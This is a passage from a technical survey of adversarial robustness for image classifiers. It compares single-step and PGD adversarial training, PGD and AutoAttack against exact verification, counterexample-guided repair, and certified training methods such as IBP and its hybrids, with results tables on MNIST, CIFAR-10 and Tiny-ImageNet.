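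Selection can also fail in the opposite direction by choosing a collapsed network that still withstands PGD on the validation images. This probably happened to ELLE, whose mean and standard deviation under AutoAttack match what two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce. If the same run caused the spread under ten-step PGD, the collapsed network still scored about 47% under that attack. In one of Pan's unguarded runs, the selected network classified 59.2% of validation images correctly under PGD but only 7.6% of test images under AutoAttack. The guard uses the same kind of validation test, so it would miss such a collapse too.

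### Larger perturbations and other data

The repairs differ more at larger ε. Teymourian and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at four values of ε and measured their accuracy under ten-step PGD. ATAS, the method from *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, takes smaller steps for images with larger gradients.

| Method | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
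| N-FGSM | 66.4% | 48.7% | 37.5% | 29.2% |
| SORA | 66.9% | 48.6% | 37.3% | 27.1% |
| ATAS | 61.5% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 8.9% |

N-FGSM and SORA lost accuracy steadily, as expected when the task gets harder. ATAS dropped sharply at 12/255, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points, which suggests that some of its runs collapsed. MultiGrad, which changes only the pixels whose gradient sign agrees across three random starts, reached 36.7% at 12/255 but fell to 0.0% at 16/255. On unperturbed images at 16/255, SORA was more accurate than N-FGSM (67.7% versus 61.2%). The comparison doesn't include PGD training, so we can't tell from it how much of the decline comes from using a single step.

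PathMNIST is a harder test than CIFAR-10, even at ε = 8/255. These are the AutoAttack results:

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy, PathMNIST |
|---|---|
| GradAlign | 0.8% |
| N-FGSM | 1.9% |
| NuAT | 10.4% |
| ELLE | 34.6% |
| SORA | 35.5% |
| PGD, two steps | 40.8% |
| PGD, ten steps | 50.7% |

Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST from 18.8% to 37.1%, but the same change lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. With its standard setting, ELLE came close to SORA but took about twice as long to train and used three times as much memory.

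SORA doesn't always outperform N-FGSM. With a wider network on Tiny-ImageNet, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.3%, compared with 16.6% for N-FGSM. If finding a suitable setting for a single-step method takes several training runs, the method can easily use more compute than two-step PGD, which adds only one forward and one backward pass per batch.

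## How many violations do multi-step attacks miss?

The robust accuracies in these comparisons all come from attacks, so the true accuracies are the same or lower. Researchers have measured the difference on small networks by running exact search on the same images, but on larger networks they have to compare PGD with a stronger attack.

### What agreement between restarts proves

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times and found similar losses at the end points, which suggests that PGD comes close to the maximum loss. The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points but stayed well above the loss at a random point of the cube. Losses clustered on both ordinary and PGD-trained networks. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will find much higher losses than PGD.

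Restarts are random draws, so they have the same weakness as random sampling. Tjeng and colleagues explain PGD's success in terms of basins of attraction, where a violation's basin is the set of starting points from which PGD reaches it. If none of 100,000 restarts reaches an unusually high loss, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the basins of all maxima with such a loss together fill less than 0.003% of the cube.

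In a high-dimensional cube, a basin can easily be smaller than that. Suppose PGD reaches the highest maximum only if each of an image's 784 pixels starts in a suitable 98% of its range. The basin then fills 0.98^784 of the cube, or about one part in 8 million, and 100,000 restarts have only a 1.3% chance of hitting it. Restarts also use the same loss function, so if it steers one run away from the maximum, it can steer every run away in the same way. The runs will then all return about the same value, far below the maximum.

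### Exact counts on small networks

Tjeng and colleagues ran both PGD and exact search on the 10,000 MNIST test images. The table shows four networks with the same small convolutional design, each trained on a guaranteed bound for a different ε. For every image, exact search determined whether a perturbation within ε could cause a misclassification. The last column excludes images the network misclassified without a perturbation.

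| ε | Error without perturbation | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD failed to find a violation for 976 images that had one. Exact search found a violation for every image on which PGD succeeded. On a PGD-trained network with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs, PGD missed 12% of the vulnerable images at ε = 0.1.

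Wong and colleagues used exact search to check whether FGSM-RS training produces real robustness. They trained two networks of the same small design at ε = 0.3 and tested them at ε = 0.1, using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

| Training | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy under PGD | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.20% | 97.66% | 96.7% |
| FGSM-RS | 99.20% | 97.53% | 96.8% |

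PGD overstated the robustness of each network by less than one percentage point, so the robustness from FGSM-RS training was real. But only about 2.5% of the images were correctly classified but vulnerable. If the verified figures are exact, PGD missed 38% of these vulnerable images on the first network and 30% on the second, even with ten restarts. Verification also reverses the robustness ranking of the two networks, but the verified difference is only about ten images.

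### How far away the missed violations are

Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by the distance to their nearest violation, measured as the largest change to any pixel. With a single random start, PGD nearly always succeeded when this distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. They expected this, because violations usually fill more of the cube and have larger basins when the nearest one is close. PGD also did worse on networks trained for a larger ε, even when the nearest violation was equally far away. Tjeng and colleagues warn that training could push violations close to ε, which would make a network look robust to PGD without being robust.

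Violations near the edge are sometimes easy to find. If we shrink the one-input network's interval to between −0.45 and 0.45, violations fill only 1.4% of it, but every PGD run finds one because the margin falls all the way to the right-hand end. On the original interval, violations fill 6.25%, yet half of the runs with a step of 0.25 miss them.

Other researchers measured the distances directly. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class. They took ten MNIST images and all nine wrong classes for each, then used Reluplex to find the smallest perturbation to within 0.001. The networks had only 72 hidden neurons, and many searches still timed out. These are the averages for the searches that finished:

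| Network | Searches finished | Distance found by the attack | Smallest distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| PGD training | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that iterative attacks are close to optimal and that this supports the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on ε. For an image with the average distances for the PGD-trained network, the attack would find no violation within ε = 0.2, even though one exists at 0.193. In many individual cases, the nearest violation was 30% to 40% closer than the one the attack found.

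These cases also show why restarts may not help. Random steps before the descent made little difference, but a small step towards the known nearest violation was enough for the attack to find it. When the attack did poorly for one wrong class, it often did poorly for others, because for most of them the gradient initially led away from the nearest violation.

The same experiment gives strong evidence that PGD training works on a small network. In the 35 cases that Reluplex solved for both networks, PGD training increased the average smallest distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Since these distances are proven minimums, the improvement can't be due to a weak attack.

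The number of images an attack will miss at a given ε depends on how many have their nearest violation just inside it. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimated the critical ε, the largest perturbation size at which an image is still provably safe, for about 100 training images and 100 test images on each of 12 MNIST networks. They ran a complete verifier at values of ε 0.002 apart, so the results are narrow ranges. Of the 2,301 searches, 61 gave a wider range because the verifier ran out of time or memory or hit another error. Searches on the training images averaged 12 verifier runs and 3.5 hours of processor time each.

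For 11 of the 12 networks, which all had ordinary training, the critical values fitted a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. To see what this implies, suppose that the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that an attack succeeds only if ε is at least 10% above the critical value:

| ε relative to the median critical value | Images with a violation | Missed, as a share of all images | Missed, as a share of images with a violation |
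|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8.3% | 2.5% | 31% |
| Equal | 50.0% | 7.6% | 15% |
| Double | 91.7% | 3.3% | 4% |

When most images are robust, as in the first row, an attack can miss a large share of the violations and still overstate robust accuracy by only a few percentage points. The results of Wong and colleagues fit this pattern. The exact percentages won't apply to most robust networks, since Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training usually produced distributions that weren't log-normal.

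### AutoAttack

Where exact search is too slow, a stronger attack can show that PGD missed violations. The usual choice is AutoAttack, in which Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings:

- **Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss**, run once.
- **Auto-PGD with a targeted loss**, run once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. This uses a version of their loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.
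- **FAB**, also run for nine wrong classes. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, instead of the highest loss within the cube.
- **Square Attack**, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It evaluates the network up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients.

Each gradient-based run takes 100 steps. AutoAttack counts an image as vulnerable if any of the four attacks succeeds.

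The choice of loss made more difference than Auto-PGD's step-size rule. The rule lowered the average robust accuracy of 43 networks by less than one percentage point, and switching Auto-PGD from the cross-entropy loss to the scale-free loss lowered it by another 5.5 points, to 48.53%.

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks from published defences and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, with a difference of over 10 points for 13 of them. For one CIFAR-10 defence, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left an accuracy of 71.40%, while the targeted version reduced it to 37.54%. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the same two attacks left 44.75% and 44.28%, and the full AutoAttack left 44.04%. The conjecture of Mądry and colleagues therefore holds up well on their own CIFAR-10 network but fails badly on some networks trained in other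 ways.

Auto-PGD did less well on their MNIST network. Both versions left robust accuracy at 90.57%, whereas Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 88.56%. Square Attack was the strongest or joint strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST networks. This suggests that gradients are not very useful for finding adversarial examples on these networks, even though most exact comparisons rely on MNIST.

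AutoAttack also found many more violations than PGD on the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues trained with FGSM-RS. They reported 88.77% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3, while accuracy under AutoAttack was 82.93%. The copy that Croce and Hein tested had slightly lower ordinary accuracy, which may explain part of the difference. On the same copy, though, accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss was 86.68%, 3.75 points higher than under AutoAttack.

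### From PGD-50 to AutoAttack

Every violation AutoAttack finds is real, so a drop in accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack is a lower bound on what PGD missed. Pan and Yao ran both attacks on every method in their benchmark. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for PGD with 50 steps (PGD-50), averaged over three training runs. It includes SSAT, the training method Kim and colleagues proposed along with their account of catastrophic overfitting.

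| Training method | PGD-50 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Drop, points | Vulnerable images that PGD-50 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without weight averaging | 46.31% | 44.33% | 1.98 | at least 5% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.68 | at least 12% |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.10% | 4.53 | at least 14% |
| N-FGSM | 53.07% | 47.77% | 5.30 | at least 17% |
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% | 5.98 | at least 19% |
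| SSAT | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.13 | at least 28% |

Running PGD for longer would probably not close the gap. For a model trained with PGD and weight averaging, increasing the PGD attack from 10 to 50 steps lowered accuracy by 0.88 points, and switching to AutoAttack lowered it by another 3.68.

The gap can also change which method looks best. LIET leads PGD training with weight averaging by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 0.5 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, PGD overstates robustness more for the single-step methods in the table than for PGD training. But on CIFAR-100, the gap was smaller for SSAT (4.3 points) than for PGD training with weight averaging (5.0).

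AutoAttack also misses violations. Pan and Yao tried a newer method, CR Attack, which lowered accuracy from 21.44% under AutoAttack to 20.81% on the PGD-trained CIFAR-100 networks without weight averaging. On some other networks, CR Attack was much weaker than AutoAttack.

In *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) found closer violations with a search based on a verifier. The search starts by solving the relaxed linear program, whose solution may give some ReLUs impossible outputs, and adds up the errors in those outputs. In the one-input network, the relaxed minimum at d = 0.5 gives relu(d − 0.25) an output of 0.5625 instead of 0.25, an error of 0.3125. The search then repeatedly changes which ReLUs it assumes to be on or off, favouring changes that reduce the total error. If the total reaches zero, the solution is a real violation.

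In 53.3% of 120 MNIST cases, this search found a smaller successful perturbation than AutoAttack did. The reduction was 26.3% on average and 58% at most. At any ε between the two sizes, AutoAttack's result would have made the image look robust.

A proof of robustness can give an upper bound on how many violations AutoAttack misses. One MNIST network in the tests of Croce and Hein has a verified accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 93.96%, so it missed violations for at most 0.64% of the test images. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered it only to 95.32%, so it missed violations for between 1.36% and 2.00% of the images.

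### The networks that exact search can handle

That network was trained to make proofs easier, as were many others in the exact comparisons. Wong and colleagues could verify their MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.3, the value they had used in training, because the mixed-integer programs became too large. The same problem kept them from verifying networks on larger data sets. Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification took too much computation to give dependable results for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs.

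The effect of this selection is hard to predict. Networks trained on a guaranteed bound tend to have fewer unstable ReLUs, so they are closer to linear around each image, which should make them easier to attack with PGD. But PGD was no more successful on the small convolutional networks of Tjeng and colleagues at large ε, where it missed up to 43% of the vulnerable images. When they trained the same design with PGD at ε = 0.1, the solver ran out of time on 3% of the test images. PGD found an error of 4.10%, and the true error was between 4.21% and 7.21%. PGD therefore missed between 3% and 50% of the vulnerable images, depending on how many of the unsettled ones were vulnerable.

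Tjeng and colleagues nearly determined the exact miss rate for two CIFAR-10 networks trained using a guaranteed bound. PGD missed 15% to 18% of the vulnerable images on the smaller network at ε = 2/255, and 18% to 23% on a residual network at ε = 8/255. The residual network misclassified 72.93% of the unperturbed images, so its miss rate is weak evidence about the much more accurate networks in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

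### Rounding errors in proofs

Exact search can also miss violations, because computers round numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can use this to defeat the proofs of MIPVerify, the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built. They took 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images that MIPVerify had declared robust, and used three steps:

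1. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove that it was robust.
2. They had the verifier find the perturbation with the lowest margin, which was barely above zero.
3. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel and kept those that lowered the margin in the software that actually ran the network.

They repeated this for five ways of computing the network's convolutions on CPUs and GPUs, each with its own rounding errors. They found violations in 82 of 320 combinations, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

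These failures probably have little effect on the comparisons between PGD and exact search. Jia and Rinard built images at the limit of what the verifier could prove, and their random changes never overcame a margin above 0.00032. Few ordinary test images are likely to be that close to the limit. The danger is greater when an attacker can choose the image or supply the network. Jia and Rinard also built a network that CROWN, an incomplete verifier, wrongly certified as robust.

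Proving robustness for a slightly larger ε than necessary does not guarantee protection against rounding errors, because a network can amplify them by any amount. A solver with exact arithmetic would probably be too slow, and its proofs would apply only to networks that also run in exact arithmetic. Verifiers can instead widen their bounds to allow for rounding, but the proof then depends on how the software performs the calculation. Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting weights and activations to a coarse grid of values, so that the software can round away any numerical error and match the verifier exactly.

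## Can exact search or a guaranteed bound be used in training after all?

Exact search is too slow to run at every weight update, but a training algorithm can use it occasionally on a network that already works well. The algorithm can also replace the exact worst-case loss with a guaranteed upper bound, which takes little longer to compute than the network's output.

### Repairing a network one violation at a time

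Counterexample-guided repair starts from a trained network and repeats two steps:

1. A verifier searches for a violation. If none exists, the repair is complete.
2. An optimiser changes the weights so that the property holds at this violation and at all the earlier ones, while the network stays as good as possible at its original task.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, describe repair as a problem of robust optimisation:

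minimise J(θ) subject to m(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every allowed input x.

J measures how much the repair harms the network, for example by the training loss or the distance from the original weights. The problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each x. Each repair step solves an easier problem with only finitely many of them. Scenario optimisation does the same, but it draws the points at random instead of finding them by search.

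If the loop ends, its result solves the full problem. Removing constraints cannot raise the minimum of J, so if the best weights for the short list satisfy every constraint, they are also optimal for the full list.

In the one-input network, suppose the optimiser can change only the coefficient w, which starts at 3, and makes the smallest change that removes the violation it is given. The worst violation is at d = 0.5, where the margin is 0.5 − 0.25w. Lowering w to 2 raises this margin to zero, and the next search finds no violation. If the verifier instead returns the violation at d = 0.55, w only has to fall to 2.83. This leaves a margin of −0.21 at d = 0.5, so the loop must continue.

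### When the loop is certain to end

Boetius and colleagues asked whether repair always finishes after a finite number of steps:

| Model | Allowed inputs | Violation returned | Always ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded region with flat sides | The worst | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | The worst, at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | The worst | Unknown |
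| Neural network | Unbounded | The worst | No |
| Any model | Any | Any violation | No |

For a linear model, the worst violation is always at a corner of the region. Once the optimiser has corrected a corner, the property can't be violated there again, so the loop ends when there are no corners left to correct. This is a weak guarantee for an image, because a cube with 784 coordinates has 2^784 corners. The proof doesn't carry over to neural networks, where the worst point can also be inside the region and can move whenever the weights change. It therefore remains open whether the loop ends for local robustness and the ACAS Xu properties.

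With unbounded inputs, repair can move away from a solution. In one of the paper's examples, the weight θ = −1 satisfies the property, but repair starts from a positive θ. Each counterexample is at least as large as θ, and the optimiser then raises θ to at least 1 above that counterexample, so both grow forever.

The proof that arbitrary violations are not enough uses a model with one parameter. Its output is θ − x, and the output must be at least zero for every x between 0 and 1. The optimiser keeps θ as close to zero as it can, so the correct answer is θ = 1. A verifier that returns the worst violation finds x = 1 immediately, and one repair step is enough. But a verifier that may return any violation could produce the sequence

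1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3, …, 1/2 − 1/(N + 2), …

After each step, θ equals the latest violation, and the next violation is slightly larger. The violations approach 1/2, so θ never reaches 1 and the loop never ends. The loop could end if the verifier returned a different violation, such as x = 1.

A small safety margin prevents this failure. If the optimiser has to make θ − x at least c at each violation, every step raises θ by more than c, so the loop ends after at most about 1/c steps. The repair tool in Boetius and colleagues' experiments used c = 0.0001, which may help explain why no run took an extremely large number of steps. The same argument works for a neural network on a bounded region if the network's slope stays below a fixed limit L throughout the repair. Correcting a violation then makes a small cube around it safe, extending c/L in every direction, and the region has room for only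 finitely many violations that far apart. With hundreds of inputs, though, the maximum number of violations is still astronomically large.

### Attack first, verify last

Boetius and colleagues also tested whether finding the worst violations justifies the extra search. They ran the verifier ERAN with exact methods and modified it so that it could either stop at the first violation or continue to the worst one. On MNIST, they repaired a small convolutional network 50 times, each time for a different group of 25 training images with ε = 0.03. They also repaired 34 ACAS Xu networks that violated the property about a distant, slow intruder.

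On both tasks, searching for the worst violation usually reduced the number of repair steps but increased the total time. Within the three-hour limit, stopping at the first violation led to a successful repair in every case. Searching for the worst one succeeded in 96% of the MNIST cases and about 82% of the ACAS Xu cases. The choice barely affected the accuracy of the repaired networks.

They then ran a gradient attack, a form of PGD with ten random starts, to look for violations before using the verifier. On MNIST, the attack was about ten times as fast as the verifier that stopped at the first violation, and it sometimes found larger violations. Repair with the attack was the fastest method in 70% of the MNIST cases, compared with 26% for that verifier alone. On ACAS Xu, the attack generally found no violations, although all 34 networks had them.

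Even on MNIST, the verifier often found more violations after the attack had stopped finding any. It is therefore practical to collect violations with an attack until it finds no more, then switch to a verifier, whose last run proves that none remain.

Running attacks before computing bounds also saves time when there is nothing to repair. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) first ran FGSM and an iterative version of it on MNIST images with ε = 0.1. The attacks settled 40% of the images, and the average time fell from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. Skipping 40% of the images can't by itself explain a fivefold speedup. Either the skipped images would have taken much longer to verify than the others, or the two runs differed in some other way.

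Repair works best when the worst points are known in advance. Boetius and colleagues repaired linear models with one input, which are used to look up entries in a database. They replaced each "for every" with constraints at the two ends of an interval and solved the whole problem at once. This repaired 72% of the models for the stricter of two error limits, compared with 58% and 30% for two methods that used the repair loop. The method is exact except for a small safety margin it adds, so no repair that satisfies the limit with that margin exists for the remaining 28%.

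Repair is still far from replacing robustness training for image classifiers. Each MNIST repair guaranteed robustness around 25 training images but not around new ones, and Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that specifications of this size have no practical relevance.

### Interval bound propagation

Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss in every weight update. If the bound for a training image is low enough, it proves that the network is robust at that image.

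Early methods obtained guaranteed bounds by solving an optimisation problem for each training image. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) instead trained a second network to predict the solution. Their formula gives a valid upper bound for any values of the variables being optimised, so an inaccurate prediction only makes the bound looser.

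Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs no optimisation at all. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), it is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods. It uses interval arithmetic to pass a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network:

1. The input limits are x − ε and x + ε for each coordinate.
2. For a weighted sum, the lower limit combines the lower limits of the terms with positive weights and the upper limits of those with negative weights. The upper limit does the reverse.
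3. For a ReLU, the new limits are the ReLU of the old ones.
4. The last layer computes the margin, and its lower limit gives the upper bound on the loss.

The one-input network, with its three ReLUs, computes the margin as 2 − relu(d + 1) − 3 relu(d − 0.25) + 8 relu(d − 0.5). For d between −1 and 1, IBP gives:

| ReLU | Limits before the ReLU | Limits after it | Weight in the margin | Lowest contribution |
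|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu(d + 1) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −1 | −2 |
| relu(d − 0.25) | −1.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 | −3 | −2.25 |
| relu(d − 0.5) | −1.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | +8 | 0 |

Adding the constant 2 gives a lower bound of −2.25 on the margin, while the true minimum is −0.25. IBP's bound is lower because it treats the three ReLUs as independent, even though the first two contributions require d = 1 and the third requires d to be at most 0.5.

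| Method | Lowest margin reported | Corresponding loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.75 | 0.16 |
| Exact search | −0.25 | 0.83 |
| Linear program with relaxed ReLUs | −1.19 | 1.45 |
| IBP | −2.25 | 2.35 |

FGSM underestimates the worst-case loss while IBP overestimates it, and this difference affects training. Starting from the same weights as before, a = 1 and w = 3, one gradient step of size 1 on the IBP loss gives a = 0.10 and w = 2.32. This raises the true lowest margin to 0.37, so the network is now robust. The same step on the loss at the worst point left a margin of −0.07.

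But the IBP bound is still −0.84, so training continues to flatten a network that is already safe. Certified training can reduce accuracy in this way because it requires the network to be safe even for combinations of ReLU outputs that no input can produce.

The bounds of an untrained network can be so wide that training on them from the start is unstable. Training therefore often begins with the ordinary loss for an epoch or more, then raises ε gradually from zero. Some methods also gradually shift the weight from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss during this phase. Later researchers dropped this shift, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that it is important for getting the best results.

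### Why a looser bound can train better

A tighter bound is better for proving robustness but can be worse for training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes the success of the loosest bounds in training to their smoothness and continuity. Gradient descent relies on small changes in the weights having small, predictable effects on the loss.

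The one-input network shows how a usually tighter method can lack this property. For the slope of the line below each unstable ReLU, a common rule in linear bound propagation picks 1 if the ReLU's input range extends further above zero than below it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose we replace the threshold 0.5 in relu(d − 0.5) with a value near zero:

| Threshold | True lowest margin | IBP | Linear bounds with this rule |
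|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | about 1 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| Just below 0 | about 1 | −2.25 | about −6 |

The network hardly changes, but the linear bound suddenly drops by 3.75, which can't be predicted from the bound's gradient. Optimising the slope, as α,β-CROWN does, would remove this jump but would require another optimisation within each training step.

Tighter bounds sometimes work better than looser ones in training. CROWN-IBP uses IBP inside the network and tighter linear bounds for the final output. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned both methods on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP beat IBP by about five points in both ordinary and certified accuracy. At ε = 8/255 it had no clear advantage, and the best settings relied almost entirely on plain IBP bounds by the end of training. De Palma also cites evidence that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more functions,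 as well as efforts to make such training easier.

### A small box around an attacked point

Hybrid methods combine an attack with a bound. SABR first runs PGD, then applies IBP to a small cube around the point it finds. The cube has radius τε, with τ between 0 and 1, and the algorithm moves its centre inwards if the cube would otherwise extend beyond the perturbation set.

The table shows the lower bound on the margin inside the small cube for the one-input network. PGD gives the point d = 0.5, and FGSM gives d = 1.

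| τ | Around PGD's point | Around FGSM's point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (attack only) | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | −0.29 | 1.59 |
| 0.1 | −0.65 | 0.15 |
| 1 (ordinary IBP) | −2.25 | −2.25 |

A good attack with a small τ gives a result close to the true minimum of −0.25, but with a bad attack the network still looks safe at τ = 0.1 despite the violation at d = 0.5. The bound is valid only inside the small cube, so a guarantee for the whole perturbation set has to come from exact search after training.

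MTL-IBP computes the two losses separately and trains on

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked point).

CC-IBP mixes the margins instead of the losses. All three methods can range continuously from training on attacks to training on a guaranteed bound.

The best settings often put nearly all the weight on the attack loss. De Palma used α = 0.004 for MTL-IBP and 0.01 for CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, but 0.5 for both with ε = 8/255. The bound probably influences training more than these weights suggest, since the IBP loss can be much larger than the attack loss.

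The bound also seems to protect against catastrophic overfitting. At ε = 8/255, the CC-IBP runs used a single gradient-sign step of 10ε from a random start, which moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient to −ε or ε. The same kind of training collapsed for Wong and colleagues, but the CC-IBP networks averaged 36.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, and exact search proved robustness for 34.9% of the test images. A likely reason is that the IBP loss responds to violations anywhere in the cube, so training can't lower the total loss just by making the attack fail. The network and training schedule also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound.

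### Proved accuracy and accuracy under attack

De Palma compared PGD training with a hybrid called CC-Dist on the same seven-layer convolutional architecture. CC-Dist adds a penalty to CC-IBP that makes the network's internal features resemble those of a PGD-trained network.

| Data set and ε | Training | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Proved accuracy, first 500 images |
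|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | PGD | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
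| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.2% | 17.9% | 5.6% |

The first 500 images are not always representative. CC-Dist's proved accuracy over the full test sets was 27.9% on Tiny-ImageNet and 14.0% on the small ImageNet pictures.

In every comparison, certified training gives clearly higher proved accuracy but does worse on the other two measures. The verifier had 600 seconds per image, and many of its searches must have ended without an answer, so the low proved accuracy after PGD training doesn't mean that nearly all the images have violations. For the PGD-trained network at ε = 2/255, the true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere up to 73.3%. For CC-Dist, it is between 64.6% and 70.7% on the full test set.

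PGD training helps certified training even though PGD-trained networks are hard to verify. At ε = 2/255, copying the features of a PGD-trained network raised the ordinary accuracy of CC-IBP from 79.8% to 81.6% and its proved accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six runs. Copying a network with ordinary training instead lowered proved accuracy to 62.5%, measured in a single run.

On MNIST with ε = 0.1, a guarantee costs very little. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports these results:

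| Training | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy under attack | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| IBP | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |

The 0% comes from only ten images, none of which the verifier could settle within 1,000 seconds. It also depends on network size, since Wong and colleagues proved 96.7% accuracy at the same ε for a much smaller PGD-trained network. For the IBP-trained network, the accuracy under attack and the proven accuracy differ by only 0.01 percentage points, so both are almost exactly the true robust accuracy.

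Kaulen and colleagues tuned four certified methods with the same automatic procedure. Each cell gives the ordinary accuracy, then the proved accuracy, for one of the best settings:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.4% / 55.5% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% / 60.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| SABR | 82.0% / 64.1% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
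| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

Hybrids have a large advantage at small ε, but at 8/255 they gain a few points of ordinary accuracy and no proved accuracy over plain IBP. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. In De Palma's comparison, SortNet has the highest proved accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 40.4%. Its architecture limits how fast the output can change, and its ordinary accuracy of 54.8% is about the same as that of the hybrids.

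All these figures are somewhat optimistic because researchers usually tune training settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues followed this practice for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 tuning on separate validation images. The results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. De Palma also tuned on the evaluation images.

### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10

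Deshmukh and colleagues reach a different conclusion about CIFAR-10. They report that certified training works better on MNIST and that PGD training works far better on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Verified, MNIST, ε = 0.01 | Verified, MNIST, ε = 0.08 | Verified, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.001 | Verified, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3% | 0% | 82% | 1% |
| IBP | 18% | 78% | 78% | 1% |
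| PGD | 30% | 65% | 94% | 67% |

They suggest that interval bounds become too loose when the number of inputs rises from 784 to 3,072. The number of inputs can't be the whole explanation, because hybrid methods achieve substantial proved accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 12,288 inputs. On CIFAR-10, *CTBENCH* reports 56.0% proved accuracy for plain IBP at ε = 2/255 (about 0.0078), where Deshmukh and colleagues found almost none.

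The difference probably comes from the training set-up. PGD training used ε = 8/255 but IBP training used only 2/255, both on small networks without convolutions. The IBP networks performed about the same as the ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the certified training had little effect.

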